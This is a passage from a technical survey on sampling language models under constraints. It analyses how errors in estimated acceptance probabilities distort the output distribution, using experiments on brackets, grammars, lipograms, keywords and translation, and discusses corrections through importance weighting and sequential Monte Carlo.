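The experiment measured how long the samplers took to find an acceptable text, not their distance from p*. It used 8, 9 or 10 blocks of four digits, and later of five, so the texts had 32 to 50 digits. After every 1,000 batches of 128 training texts, the networks were saved and each sampler generated 100 texts, with a limit of one minute per text. With all but the earliest saved networks, ordinary reweighting was slower and hit the time limit more often than the sampler that can delete tokens. Its disadvantage grew with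 the number and length of the blocks. This is consistent with the number of attempts growing exponentially, but the reported average times leave out the texts that hit the limit, so they understate the growth and can't confirm its rate.

For eight blocks of five digits, Rohatgi and colleagues also measured how often q makes a fatal choice at each position (the dead-end share d(s) from the divergence formula), averaged over 100 prefixes from p*. They conclude that training works much better for the last digit of a block than for the one before it. The measurement is weak evidence about the last digit, because the base model always writes 0 there after an acceptable prefix, so q cannot go wrong whatever the estimate. The running times are better evidence, since deleting tokens only helps if a failed block can be detected from the estimates.

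Another difficulty, besides parity, is that a late estimate adds much less to the expected squared error in the first block than in the last, although a wrong digit in either block makes acceptance impossible. With eight blocks, the true values for the decisive digit in the first block are 0 and 1/128, and a late estimate is 1/256 for both, which adds 0.000015 to the expected squared error. In the last block, a late estimate adds 0.002, which is 128 times as much.

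### Balanced brackets

In the third task, the base model is a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Rohatgi and colleagues trained it from scratch on balanced strings of 32 brackets, in which 80% of the brackets were square and 20% round. It completes typical prefixes almost perfectly but often fails after prefixes with many round brackets, a kind that was rare in training.

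They picked one such prefix of 16 round brackets and trained the estimator on 10,000 completions by the base model. Each sampler then generated 3,000 completions of 17 tokens, including a final end-of-text token. In this experiment, even the last token relied on a trained estimate instead of the exact check.

| Sampler | Valid completions | Different valid completions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.8% | 43 |
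| Ordinary reweighting | 58.0% | 132 |
| Sampler that can delete tokens | 93.2% | 137 |
| Best of 8 candidates at each token | 97.5% | 18 |
| Best of 32 candidates at each token | 92.6% | 1 |

Ordinary reweighting produces invalid text 42% of the time, while every text from p* is valid. Its total variation distance from p* is therefore at least 0.42, and KL(p*‖q) is at least −ln 0.58, or 0.54 nats. For the base model, the divergence is −ln 0.028, or 3.6 nats. A loss of 3.2% to dead ends at each of the 17 tokens is enough to produce the 42% failure rate.

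The last two rows of the table show why accuracy can't be used to measure distance from the true conditional. These samplers draw several candidates from the base model and keep the one with the highest estimated acceptance probability. With 32 candidates, all 2,778 valid outputs were the same string, while the base model's roughly 84 valid outputs included 43 different strings.

A second experiment applied the exact check at the end, so every output was valid and only the proportions could be wrong. It used 12 unusual prefixes, after which the base model succeeded 1.7% to 6.2% of the time. For each sampler, the experimenters made a histogram of the opening brackets' positions in 1,000 texts, then summed the absolute differences between it and the same histogram for 10,000 texts from p*.

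After 40 passes through the training data, this error ranged from 0.24 to 0.54 for ordinary reweighting and averaged 0.39. The sampler that can delete tokens averaged 0.25 and had a lower error on all 12 prefixes. Some of the error is chance, since the histograms come from finite samples. The measure is also coarse because it ignores bracket type.

The average error was higher for the six prefixes with the highest acceptance rates (0.43) than for the other six (0.34), though one might expect the opposite. I wouldn't read much into this, because the prefixes also differ in how many brackets are still open, and therefore in how many ways there are to finish the text.

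For one prefix, Rohatgi and colleagues generated 1,000 completions with ordinary reweighting, about half of which were valid, and recorded the first token after which no valid completion was possible. This token was most often at position 4, 5, 6 or 8 out of 17. After such a mistake, the average estimate fell quickly compared with texts that had no mistake. The estimate therefore fell too late again, after the mistaken token had already been sampled from q. Ordinary reweighting cannot use the drop at that point, because every candidate for the next token leads to an invalid text.

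The fall is also direct evidence of inconsistency. Consistent estimates would never fall on average under q, because q favours tokens with high estimates.

All the bracket experiments used the same length, so they can't distinguish linear from square-root growth. They also didn't test large vocabularies. The bracket model's vocabulary has eight tokens, two of which never occur in its training data, whereas a normal language model's has tens of thousands or more. With a vocabulary that large, most candidates never appear after a similar prefix in the estimator's training data, so their estimates are extrapolations. Suppose p* gives a total of 1% to thousands of rare tokens, and the estimator is fifty times too high for all of them and correct for the rest. These tokens then get 0.5/1.49, or 34%, of the probability under q.

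### Measuring the divergence from both sides

For ordinary language models, nobody can list all the texts, but it is still possible to enclose the divergence between bounds. Zhao and colleagues did this in 2024 with small models. Their method gives each text the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x) if it is acceptable and 0 otherwise. The average weight under q is V0 (as long as q can produce every acceptable text), and the two divergences are

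KL(q‖p*) = ln V0 − (the average of ln w under q),

KL(p*‖q) = (the average of ln w under p*) − ln V0.

Since neither divergence is negative, ln V0 lies between the average log-weight under q and the average under p*. In the colour example with the overestimate for red, "red blue" has weight 0.18 and "blue red" has weight 0.36. The average log-weight is −1.253 under q and −1.160 under p*, and ln V0 = ln 0.30 = −1.204.

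Averaging the weights of K texts before taking the logarithm narrows the interval. For the lower bound, all K texts come from q, and for the upper bound, one of them is an exact sample from p*. Both bounds approach ln V0 as K grows. An error in ln V0 raises one divergence and lowers the other by the same amount, so it doesn't change their sum.

The need for an exact sample restricts the method more than the length of the texts does. In one test, a story counted as acceptable only if a classifier gave it a probability above 99% of being toxic, and finding one could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. In a gap-filling task, Zhao and colleagues avoided this search by generating 25 tokens with the base model and treating the last 10 as the condition. The first 15 are then an exact sample from the conditional distribution given those 10.

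The experiments compared four ways of training the estimates. A 33-million-parameter model generated the stories, and GPT-2 Medium generated the product reviews. In both tasks, the classifier's probability replaced the pass-or-fail check, which amounts to conditioning on a random verdict that passes with that probability. Each table cell lists KL(p*‖q) first and KL(q‖p*) second, in nats.

| Training method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Filling a gap |
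|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 1.07 / 1.11 | 0.47 / 0.55 | 8.9 / 23.9 |
| Consistency penalty | 1.42 / 1.52 | 0.81 / 0.94 | 15.0 / 31.4 |
| Telling p* from p | 1.98 / 1.71 | 0.59 / 0.73 | 7.4 / 20.3 |
| Predicting acceptance, as in *FUDGE* | 2.00 / 3.24 | 0.77 / 1.01 | 19.9 / 60.9 |

The contrastive method raises the estimates on prefixes from p* and lowers them on prefixes from the distribution that the current estimates imply. The third method trains a classifier to distinguish prefixes of p* from prefixes of the base model. An ideal classifier's odds are p*(s)/p(s) = V(s)/V0, which is sufficient for the reweighting rule.

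The *FUDGE* loss did worst on the stories and the gaps, though on the stories its KL(p*‖q) was nearly the same as the third method's. This would be expected from a loss that gives little weight to errors where acceptance is rare, but the experiment did not isolate the cause. On both tasks, its KL(q‖p*) was also much larger than its KL(p*‖q), so q often generated texts that p* almost never produces.

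The divergence can be large even on short texts. In the gap task, the best of the four methods still had a KL(p*‖q) of 7.4 nats over 15 tokens, or about half a nat per token. A typical text from p* was about 1,700 times too rare under q. We can't tell from the table whether the divergence grows linearly with length, because each task has its own model, condition and training data, and the table doesn't compare different lengths within any task.

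### Grammars

The grammar mask is the only estimator in this section whose error doesn't need to be measured in a small example. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* that masking can distort a model's distribution. Nie and colleagues (2026) extended this to speculative decoding, where a fast model proposes tokens and the main model checks them.

Özgü and colleagues use a five-digit example in which a text must be all zeros or begin with 1. If the texts have length T instead, the mask still gives the all-zeros text probability 1/2, while the correct probability is 1/(2^(T−1) + 1).

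| Digits | Total variation | KL(p*‖q), nats | KL(q‖p*), nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.498 | 0.68 | 2.43 |
| 20 | 0.500 | 0.69 | 5.89 |

Total variation and KL(p*‖q) level off, because only the first digit has the wrong probability and that probability can't get much worse than 1/2. KL(q‖p*) keeps growing by about 0.35 nats per digit, because q gives the string of zeros probability 1/2 while its probability under p* keeps shrinking as digits are added. The same estimator's error therefore levels off or grows linearly depending on the measure, and none of the three measures grows at a square-root rate.

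Park and colleagues proposed correcting the mask using the samples it produces. Their method, Adaptive Sampling with Approximate Expected Futures, starts with estimates that are too high and lowers them whenever a sample shows that some prefixes are invalid. In the five-digit example, one sample of 00000 is enough to make the estimate for 0 exact. It shows that 01, 001, 0001 and 00001 are invalid. These prefixes make up 15/16 of the probability after an opening 0, so the estimate drops from 1 to 1/16.

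This is rare in larger grammars. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports that in experiments by Park and colleagues, the method could take thousands of samples to start converging. This result concerns the number of samples, so it is not evidence about growth with length.

*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains the slowness by describing the method as sampling without replacement. The program samples from the base model, removes each invalid text it generates from the distribution, and samples again. This works well if a few errors account for most of the probability of invalid text, but the number of possible errors can grow exponentially with the length of the text.

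In this form, the valid texts have the right proportions from the start, and the only distortion comes from invalid texts that the program has not yet found. If their total probability under the base model is u, a single draw has

KL(p*‖q) = ln((V0 + u)/V0).

With V0 = 0.01, the divergence starts at 4.6 nats. Finding half of the invalid probability lowers it only to 3.9 nats. After finding 99%, 0.69 nats remain and half of all draws still fail.

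## Experiments with pretrained language models, where the distortion is measured indirectly

In the small tasks, the distance from p* could be measured by counting how often each text appeared or by averaging log-ratios over exact samples. Both are difficult with a pretrained language model. Rohatgi and colleagues ran two experiments with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model with about 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary. There are too many possible texts of 32 tokens to count how often each appears, and the log-ratio of a text requires q(x), which depends on the estimates for every candidate at every step. If the estimator reads the model's internal states, the model has to run once for each candidate at each step, or about 4.8 million times for a single text. An estimator that outputs a value for every token at once, like the one by Meng and colleagues, avoids these separate runs, but drawing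 exact samples from p* may still take a lot of computation.

Most experiments therefore compare some feature of the texts, such as their length, or rate the texts one at a time.

### What can stand in for the divergence

A histogram groups texts by a feature, which can hide differences between two distributions but cannot create them. The total variation distance between two exact histograms is therefore at most the distance between the distributions over texts, and it can be zero even when those distributions differ. In the colour example, "red blue" and "blue red" both contain one red token, so a histogram of the number of red tokens would look the same under p* and q.

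Counting distinct texts measures a sampler's diversity, which is informative only when compared with the diversity of samples from p*. A sampler can match p* in the number of distinct texts and still produce them in the wrong proportions.

The likelihood of the texts under the base model has an exact relation to the divergence. If every text from q passes, then

KL(q‖p*) = (the average of ln q(x) under q) − (the average of ln p(x) under q) + ln V0.

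A higher average likelihood lowers the divergence only if the first term stays the same. A sampler that keeps producing a few very likely texts raises both averages. For example, always writing "blue red" gives an average ln p(x) of −1.43, compared with −1.70 for p* and −1.89 for the q that overestimates red. This is the highest average of the three, but the sampler's divergence from p* is 0.22 nats, compared with 0.05 for q.

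Quality ratings have the same weakness. The true conditional distribution p* keeps the relative probabilities of the base model's acceptable texts, including the clumsy ones, so a sampler that produces better text on average than p* also has the wrong distribution.

### Test cases for a Python function

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes the task that comes closest to a direct comparison. CodeLlama, a model trained to write code, has to write a test case for a short Python function that appends an item to a list. The prompt contains a worked example for another function, then the function to be tested, which has a random three-letter name. A response passes if it contains exactly one valid test case. The paper reports that a trained verifier and a sampler that can delete tokens improved accuracy, diversity and efficiency,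 but those measures don't show whether the outputs occur in the right proportions.

Rohatgi and colleagues trained their estimator, a network with one hidden layer of eight units, on 50,000 prompts with one response each. They took one prefix of random length from each response and averaged the language model's internal states over the prefix's tokens. The estimator learned to predict from this average whether the full response would pass. Each sampler then generated one passing response for each of 1,000 new prompts. The researchers also drew one response per prompt from p* by generating whole responses until one passed.

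| Measure | Ordinary reweighting | Sampler that can delete tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the histogram of list lengths | 92.2 | 69.8 |
| Error in the share of strings among the list items | about 0.015 | 0.017 |
| Share of distinct lists | 37.0% | 37.4% |

The standard errors of the two length errors are 6.6 and 8.0, so the difference of 22 is a little more than two standard errors if the two are independent. The other differences could be due to chance. The table's caption gives 20 independent runs, but the appendix gives 10. The unrounded average of 69.75 supports the caption if the length error is a difference in counts, because an average of ten whole numbers cannot end in .75.

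Part of each error must come from chance. If the list lengths were spread evenly over four values, the counts of each length in two samples of 1,000 texts from the same distribution would differ by a total of about 62 on average. If a fifth of the texts contained strings and the rest integers, chance would make the share of strings differ by about 0.014 on average. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that ordinary reweighting distorts the lengths more than the other sampler does, but it doesn't show how large the distortion is. It gives no clear evidence of distortion in the item types.

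Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that some lengths are harder to generate than others, which would bias the lengths produced by ordinary reweighting. That would be consistent with errors doing more damage where acceptance is rare. They also noticed that p* produced more distinct lists than either sampler, so both samplers probably concentrate too much on common answers.

Low errors on these measures wouldn't prove that the estimates are good, because the final check is exact and the program restarts after a failed attempt. If every unfinished text had the same estimate, the program would write the first 31 tokens with the unchanged base model and restart whenever the text could no longer pass. This is almost the same as drawing whole texts until one passes, so the proportions would be nearly right, but the estimates would save almost no work. Because of the restarts, useless estimates can look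 more accurate than estimates that provide some guidance but favour certain lengths.

To avoid scoring all 150,000 tokens, the program draws 32 candidates from the base model and chooses among them in proportion to their estimated acceptance probabilities. This shortcut causes errors of its own, even when the estimates are exact. Suppose a token has a base probability of 0.01 and an acceptance probability of 0.5, while all other tokens have an acceptance probability of 0.01. The true conditional distribution gives this token a probability of 0.34, but the program chooses it with a probability of only 0.18, because it is missing from the 32 candidates 72% of the time. The measured distortion can therefore include error from the shortcut as well as the error in V̂.

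### What the estimator reads

For the same task, Rohatgi and colleagues varied how many of the most recent tokens they included in the average of internal states. The sampler that can delete tokens was more accurate than ordinary reweighting when the average included all the generated tokens, but not when it included only the last one. They suggest that the last state mostly reflects recent tokens, although in principle it could contain everything relevant about the text. An estimator that uses only this state may not detect a mistake several tokens back.

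However, averaging makes it harder for ordinary reweighting to distinguish candidates that follow the same prefix, because they differ only in the last state. For the twentieth token, that state makes up only one twentieth of the average. Using the last state alone makes the candidates easier to distinguish, but gives the network less information about earlier mistakes. This tradeoff could explain why the gap between the samplers depends on the input.

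The comparison used three runs and measured the share of valid test cases, not the distance from p*. It shows that the choice of input changes which sampler succeeds more often. Finding out whether a better input also brings the proportions closer to p* would require a separate test with passing texts only.

### Writing without the letter "e"

The letter task needs no training. Qwen2.5-0.5B is prompted to write a one-sentence story without the letter "e", and a response passes if its 32 tokens contain neither an "e" nor the end-of-text token. The base model passes in only 6 of 10,000 attempts, so V0 is about 0.0006, with a relative standard error of about 40%. The estimate depends only on whether the text so far contains an "e" or the end-of-text token. In ordinary reweighting, it therefore acts as a mask, like those used to enforce grammars.

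In one output, a character wants to buy "two hamburgars". The base model was presumably going to write "hamburgers", and the mask blocked the usual ending only after most of the word had been generated. Under p*, a prefix so likely to be followed by an "e" would have been less probable from the start.

Drawing 32 candidates causes no extra error here. All allowed tokens have the same estimate, so a random choice among the allowed candidates gives exactly the masked distribution, provided the program draws again when every candidate is blocked. Redrawing can take many steps, and in a version with 16 tokens, one text took 148,251 steps, or about 4.7 million draws. If most of those draws occurred at one prefix, the allowed tokens there had a total probability of roughly one in five million, which the mask rescaled to 1.

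With a mask, B(s) is the total probability of the allowed tokens, and every blocked token raises q relative to p*. By the text identity, a B(s) of one in five million adds about 15 nats to the log-ratio. The acceptance rate for 16 tokens is at least as high as for 32, so ln V0 subtracts at most about 7.4 nats. That text was therefore thousands of times too likely under q. This is a single extreme case, but it is more direct evidence of distortion than a quality rating would be.

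Rohatgi and colleagues also tried a version that starts the text again when all 32 candidates at a step are blocked. With one candidate per step, this would be the same as drawing whole texts until one passes, and the proportions would be exact. With 32, the program almost never restarts at a step where half the probability is on allowed tokens, but it restarts 72% of the time where only 1% is. Restarting therefore removes many of the worst texts but leaves the milder distortions in place.

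The main comparison used 1,000 texts from each sampler and two proxy measures. GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, chose the more coherent text from each pair, with the order randomised. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a larger model from the same family as the base model, was used to calculate the average log-probability per token. The sampler that can delete tokens did better on both measures over a broad range of its settings.

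When the comparison was repeated with texts of 8 and 16 tokens, the gap in log-probability per token was larger for longer texts, so the total gap grew faster than in proportion to length. The sampler that can delete tokens won a larger share of pairs at 16 tokens than at 8, but about the same share at 16 and 32. The growth in the total gap fits the idea that masking errors accumulate, but we can't use it as a growth rate for the divergence, because the likelihood is only one of the terms in the formula and the comparison has no texts from p*.

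The reference texts would have been affordable. At the measured acceptance rate, 1,000 exact samples take about 1.7 million attempts with a very small model. The divergence itself requires even less, because for a mask that never gets stuck

KL(q‖p*) = ln V0 − (the average of Σ ln B(s_t) under q).

Each B(s_t) can be computed from the base model's next-token distribution as the masked text is generated. If the sum of −ln B(s_t) averaged 10 nats, for instance, the divergence would be about 2.6 nats. Estimating V0 from only six successes would add an error of roughly 0.4 nats, which more attempts could reduce.

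### Keywords and the consistency penalty

In 2022, Meng and colleagues tested whether consistency helps in practice by using their estimator with GPT-2 Large to write sentences that contain given keywords. On CommonGen, a collection of everyday concepts such as objects and actions, reweighting raised keyword coverage from 87.0% to 97.1%. It also raised BLEU, a score for overlap with human-written reference texts, from 23.5 to 30.8. At 97.1% coverage, at least 2.9% of the texts still miss a keyword, so the total variation distance from p* is at least 0.029 on average.

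Another experiment used a base model that never saw the keywords, so that only the reweighting could introduce them. Coverage rose from 8.5% to 96.1%. Almost none of the base model's texts passed, so the estimator first had to learn from acceptable examples. The final BLEU score was 26.2, lower than with the other base model, although coverage was almost the same. This difference need not come from estimation error, because the two base models have different true conditional distributions.

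Meng and colleagues then trained the estimator with and without their consistency penalty. With more epochs of training, the estimator without the penalty began to overfit. Its keyword coverage held up, but the quality of its sentences was less stable than with the penalty.

Since coverage hardly changed, the penalty seems to have affected which sentences the model wrote rather than whether they passed. This fits the idea that consistency stops errors from accumulating, which bounds from Meng and colleagues also support. But the penalty may simply have made overfitting harder. Comparing it with another penalty that reduces overfitting equally, and measuring B(s) and the divergence for both, would separate the two explanations. Zhao and colleagues did measure the divergence, and their results are less encouraging. Their consistency-based training method had a higher KL(p*‖q) than the contrastive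 method in all three tasks.

The training data also differed slightly from what the reweighting rule requires. For the keyword tasks, Meng and colleagues used top-p sampling at 0.8, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together have about 80% of the probability. The pass rates are therefore those of a base model without its unlikely tokens. If acceptable endings often begin with such tokens, the estimates will be too low even with unlimited data.

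### Values defined by a trained policy

A penalty makes estimates more consistent, but rarely perfectly consistent. Implicit value functions are consistent by construction. They divide a text's probability under a second trained model (called a policy in reinforcement learning) by its probability under the base model. Rohatgi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*, for the observation that implicit value functions give better guidance.

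Consistency is a plausible explanation for this advantage, but a comparison of guidance quality can't establish it. If the ratio uses the same base model that the program reweights, the base probabilities cancel and q is the second model's distribution. The experiment then compares a fine-tuned language model with a base model guided by a separate predictor. These can differ in size, training data and training objective, any of which could explain the result. To isolate consistency, an experiment would have to compare both kinds of estimate with similar error factors and measure the distance from p*.

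The guarantee of consistency also depends on which model supplies the denominator. The ratio can come from a smaller model before and after training, while the program reweights a larger model. Suppose the small model gives red and blue probability 0.5 each before training, and 0.8 and 0.2 afterwards. The ratios are 1.6 and 0.4, which average to 1 under the small model's probabilities before training. If the larger model gives red 0.6 and blue 0.4, the average is 1.12, so B(s) is no longer 1 and the values are not consistent for the larger model.

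### Better translations and stronger guidance

Researchers often report only task success in experiments with pretrained models. Meng and colleagues compared their method with *FUDGE* on translating informal Spanish speech into formal English, using the translation model MarianMT as the base. A classifier rated the formality of the output.

| Method | BLEU | Average formality |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16.98 | 0.45 |
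| *FUDGE* | 17.96 | 0.51 |
| Meng and colleagues, ordinary sampling for training | 20.84 | 0.54 |
| Meng and colleagues, temperature 5/4 | 21.04 | 0.53 |
| Meng and colleagues, temperature 5/3 | 20.77 | 0.52 |

The paper uses a temperature above 1 to make the training samples more varied, because the eight samples for a source sentence were usually identical. It attributes the gain of about three BLEU points over *FUDGE* to training on the base model's own texts.

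That may be part of the reason, but the methods also differed in several other ways. The *FUDGE* classifier learned from about 105,000 examples in an outside collection, with token-level supervision. Meng and colleagues used 80,000 translations of sentences from the task itself, with one verdict per translation. Their estimator also had access to the Spanish source, while the rule they give for *FUDGE* uses only the English text generated so far. The comparison supports their method as a whole but doesn't show how much of the gain came from more accurate acceptance probabilities.

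It also provides little information about the distribution q, because all the methods used greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest reweighted probability. In the colour example, doubling the estimate for red raises red's probability from 0.2 to 1/3, but blue remains more likely, so greedy decoding would produce "blue red" with either set of estimates.

Choosing the highest value isn't always best for task success either. In an example by Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model writes binary digits, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and each finished text has a score between 0 and 1. In a 20-digit version, a text that begins with 1 scores 1/512. A text that begins with 0 scores 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and 0 otherwise, so its average score is 1/1024. Greedy decoding with the exact average scores as values starts with 1 and always scores 1/512. Sampling texts in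 proportion to base probability times score starts with 0 a third of the time and scores about 0.33 on average.

Many systems also let guidance be strengthened by multiplying the base probability by V̂^α, where a larger α favours high estimates more strongly. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) analyses a whole-text version and proves that if the log of the verifier's score is wrong by at most δ, the error multiplies a text's weight by a factor between e^(−αδ) and e^(αδ). The paper therefore recommends choosing α according to how much one trusts the verifier. In the next-token rule, raising V̂ to the power α also multiplies the log of every error factor by α, so for small errors the divergence caused by estimation error grows roughly with α².

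A power other than 1 is wrong for sampling from p*, even with exact estimates, but it can still increase the pass rate. Suppose the first-token estimates in the colour example are exact, but the dead end "red red" again has an estimate of 0.05.

| Power α | Texts that pass | Probability of "red blue" | Total variation distance from p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 0.138 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 99.9% | 0.039 | 0.16 |

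The true conditional gives "red blue" a probability of 0.2. Doubling the power removes nearly all the failures but more than doubles the distribution's distance from p*.

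## Methods that remove accumulated error

In the letter and bracket tasks, ordinary reweighting with an exact final check still produced acceptable texts in the wrong proportions. The base model and the final check are enough to determine p*, which gives each acceptable text x probability p(x)/V0. The estimates at unfinished prefixes only help the sampler find acceptable texts. They distort the proportions because the sampler uses them to choose each token and never goes back to change one.

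If the final check is an estimate, no sampler can remove all of the error. The best available target is then the distribution proportional to p(x)V̂(x). Rohatgi and colleagues show that if the final estimates are right within a factor κ_F, this target gives each text its correct probability within a factor κ_F². By the Hoeffding bound, its KL divergence from p* is at most (ln κ_F)²/2, however long the text is. The rest of the distortion comes from using the estimates one token at a time, and it equals the product of the consistency ratios B(s). A program can compute these ratios, so it can try to correct for them.

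### Making the estimates consistent

One approach is to train the estimator until every B(s) is close to 1. Meng and colleagues add their consistency penalty, weighted by a constant λ, to the cross-entropy loss. The penalty can't replace the cross-entropy loss, because a constant estimate is also consistent. In practice, some inconsistency remains even with the penalty, and small inconsistencies can add up.

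Suppose the final check is exact, there are no dead ends, and |ln B(s)| is at most b at every prefix. By the text identity, ln(q(x)/p*(x)) then varies by at most 2Tb between texts, and the Hoeffding bound gives

KL(p*‖q) ≤ T²b²/2.

For 100 tokens and a divergence of 0.1 nats, every B(s) must be within about 0.45% of 1. The bound grows with T² because the inconsistencies can all be in the same direction. If B(s) is 1.01 at each of the 100 steps after an opening token, the estimate for that token is too low by a factor of 1.01^100, or about 2.7, although a penalty computed separately at each step would measure errors of only 1%.

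An implicit value function is the probability under a second language model π divided by the probability under the base model. It avoids this problem because its B(s) is exactly 1, even if π is badly trained. But reweighting the base model by this ratio is the same as sampling from π, so every error in π remains.

An exact final check can remove unacceptable texts, but it doesn't correct the proportions among acceptable ones. In the colour example, suppose π writes "red blue" with probability 0.3, "red red" with 0.1 and "blue red" with 0.6. If the exact check replaces the estimates for the second token, "red red" becomes impossible and "red blue" rises to 0.4. If the program instead discards failed texts and tries again, "red blue" gets 1/3. The correct value is 0.2. Correcting the proportions also requires comparing p(x) with π(x).

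### Weighting finished texts

A sampler that draws texts from q can correct their proportions by giving each text the weight p(x)V(x)/q(x). Substituting the product formula for q(x) gives

w(x) = V̂(s₀) · B(s₀)B(s₁)⋯B(s_{T−1}) · V(x)/V̂(x).

With an exact final check, the last factor is 1 for every acceptable text that q can produce. The factor V̂(s₀) is the same for all texts, so the correction weight is proportional to the product of the B(s) along the text. The numerator of each B(s) is the sum that the program already computed to renormalise the next-token probabilities.

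With red overestimated at 0.2, the weight is the product 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 for "red blue" and 1.2 for "blue red". The induced distribution gives these texts probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. Multiplying each probability by its weight gives 0.2 and 0.8, exactly the probabilities under p*.

A program can draw N texts from q and choose one with probability proportional to its weight. The result is only approximate for finite N. In the example, "red blue" has probability 0.333 for N = 1, 0.259 for N = 2 and 0.210 for N = 10. Given an upper limit M on the product, the program can get exact samples by accepting each text with probability product/M and drawing again after a rejection. With M = 1.2, it accepts every "blue red" and half of the "red blue" texts. For long texts, though, M may be so large that the program almost never accepts one.

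*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) relies on the same cancellation to combine several language models. The ideal weights for partial texts are intractable here too, so a computable substitute, called a shaping function, guides the sampler. The weights of the finished texts still equal the ordinary importance weights.

The weights can be very uneven because each is a product of many factors. In the three-letter example, the estimates are too high by a factor 1 + ε after every a. If this distorts 100 letters and ε = 0.1, N texts with uneven weights are equivalent to about N/1.25 equally weighted ones. With ε = 1, they are equivalent to only N/130,000, so a few texts with unusually many b's have nearly all the weight. Doubling the length squares both 1.25 and 130,000.

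### Resampling partial texts

Sequential Monte Carlo applies the weights during generation rather than at the end. The program writes N texts in parallel. After each token, it draws N partial texts from the current set, with replacement and in proportion to their latest weights, which tends to duplicate high-weight prefixes and remove low-weight ones. If the program draws tokens from q, the weight of a prefix s at the next step is B(s), which doesn't depend on the next token. If it draws tokens from the base model, the weight after adding token a is V̂(sa)/V̂(s).

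The grammar that accepts 00000 and all five-digit strings beginning with 1 illustrates the correction. The mask starts half of the texts with 0. After that, B(s) is 1/2 at each prefix of zeros and 1 at each prefix that starts with 1. With a large N, resampling lowers the share of texts that start with 0 from 1/2 to 1/3, then to 1/5, 1/9 and finally 1/17, which is correct. The mask still gets the first digit wrong, but resampling corrects the error as later digits are generated.

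Resampling also handles dead ends, which are partial texts with B(s) = 0. They get no copies, and copies of the other texts replace them unless all N texts are dead ends. But resampling can't correct an estimate V̂(sa) that is zero when V(sa) is positive, because no text that begins with sa survives to be reweighted. Even with unlimited N, the total variation distance from p* then equals the total probability of the missing texts under p*.

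The remaining weights look normal in that case. For example, if the estimate for red is zero, every finished text is "blue red" and all the weights are equal. A possible check is to compare the average weight with the acceptance rate measured by rollouts from the prompt. In this example, the average weight is 0.24 and the acceptance rate V0 is 0.30, so the missing texts hold 20% of the acceptable probability. The check works only if both averages are precise enough, and it doesn't identify the missing texts.

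The final N texts are also not independent, since many may continue the same early prefix. To get 1,000 independent texts, a user can run the whole procedure 1,000 times and keep one text from each run.

### How many partial texts are enough

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove guarantees for this method with imperfect values. They assume an exact final score and a limit C on V(sa)/V(s), the factor by which the exact rule can raise a token's probability. The version they analyse draws tokens from the base model. For one text taken from the final set,

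total variation ≤ √(C/N) · (T + Σ √χ²_t),

where the sum covers the prefix lengths t from 1 to T − 1. Each χ²_t measures the error of the estimates at that length:

χ²_t = E[V̂/V] · E[V/V̂] − 1,

with both averages over prefixes from p*. This uses the same two average ratios as the condition by Rohatgi and colleagues, so a few very bad estimates are harmless if p* rarely reaches them and their ratios are not too extreme.

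For a text of 100 letters with estimates that are 10% too high after the letter a, C is 1.5 and each χ²_t is 0.0023. According to the bound, reducing the total variation distance to 0.1 takes about 1.6 million partial texts. That is a lot of computation to improve on the 0.19 of ordinary reweighting, but far less than drawing whole texts until one passes, which would take about 4 × 10¹⁷ attempts.

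Nearly all of the 1.6 million comes from the term T, which remains even if every estimate is perfect. That term partly reflects a real weakness of the method. Golowich and colleagues show that with C = 2 and exact values, the method needs a number of partial texts that grows at least as fast as √T, whereas ordinary reweighting with exact values needs only one. The base model's random choices make the total weight fluctuate, and dividing by that total at every step introduces an error.

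The modified method picks a partial text s at random, extends it with a token a from the base model, and keeps the result with probability V̂(sa)/(ηV̂(s)). It repeats this until it has N new partial texts. The constant η must be at least the largest ratio V̂(sa)/V̂(s), so that no acceptance probability exceeds 1. An attempt from s succeeds with probability B(s)/η, and the tokens it keeps follow q(a|s). The method therefore samples tokens from q and resamples partial texts in proportion to B(s), without scoring the whole vocabulary.

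The term T then disappears, and the bound is Σ √χ²_t/√N. In the letter example, about 2,200 partial texts are enough for a distance of 0.1. If the estimates are too high by a factor of two instead of 10%, about 120,000 are needed, and doubling the text length quadruples that number. Without resampling, doubling the length would square the loss from uneven weights, raising it from 130,000 to about 17 billion.

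If an estimate is wrongly zero for a prefix that p* can reach, χ²_t is infinite, so very large errors need a different bound. Golowich and colleagues give a bound for the original method that includes a sum, over all lengths, of the probability under p* of prefixes whose share is too low by more than a chosen factor. Increasing N does not reduce this sum. For estimates that are right within a factor κ everywhere, they also propose a final step that accepts or rejects the whole run according to its total weight. With this step, the error falls exponentially as N grows, once N exceeds a multiple of Tκ⁴C² times a logarithm.

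They also prove a minimum number of partial texts for any method that chooses them at each length without using the estimates at later lengths. With C = 2 and estimates accurate to within a factor of e³ (about 20), such a method cannot always work with fewer than ln T/(4 ln ln T) partial texts once T is large enough. The formula gives less than one for 1,000 tokens, so the result applies only to very long texts and does not explain failures at ordinary lengths.

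One experiment tested whether these error measures predict sampling errors in a real language model. The target and the base model were both Qwen3-0.6B with the same story prompt, so every exact value was 1. The researchers distorted the values towards a version of the prompt that asked for another style, and reduced the distortion to zero by the last of 64 tokens. They measured errors in the values by KL divergence, because χ² was too noisy to estimate, and sampling errors by differences in average log-probability. Across 50 styles, with N = 32, larger errors in the values were associated with larger sampling errors.

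On ten MATH-500 problems, sharper verifier scores often gave a larger χ² but more correct answers. Golowich and colleagues suspect that sharper scores remove more of the wrong partial solutions but also lose some correct ones. Losing correct solutions matters for sampling from p*, but it may not matter to someone who needs only one correct answer.

### A walk that can delete tokens

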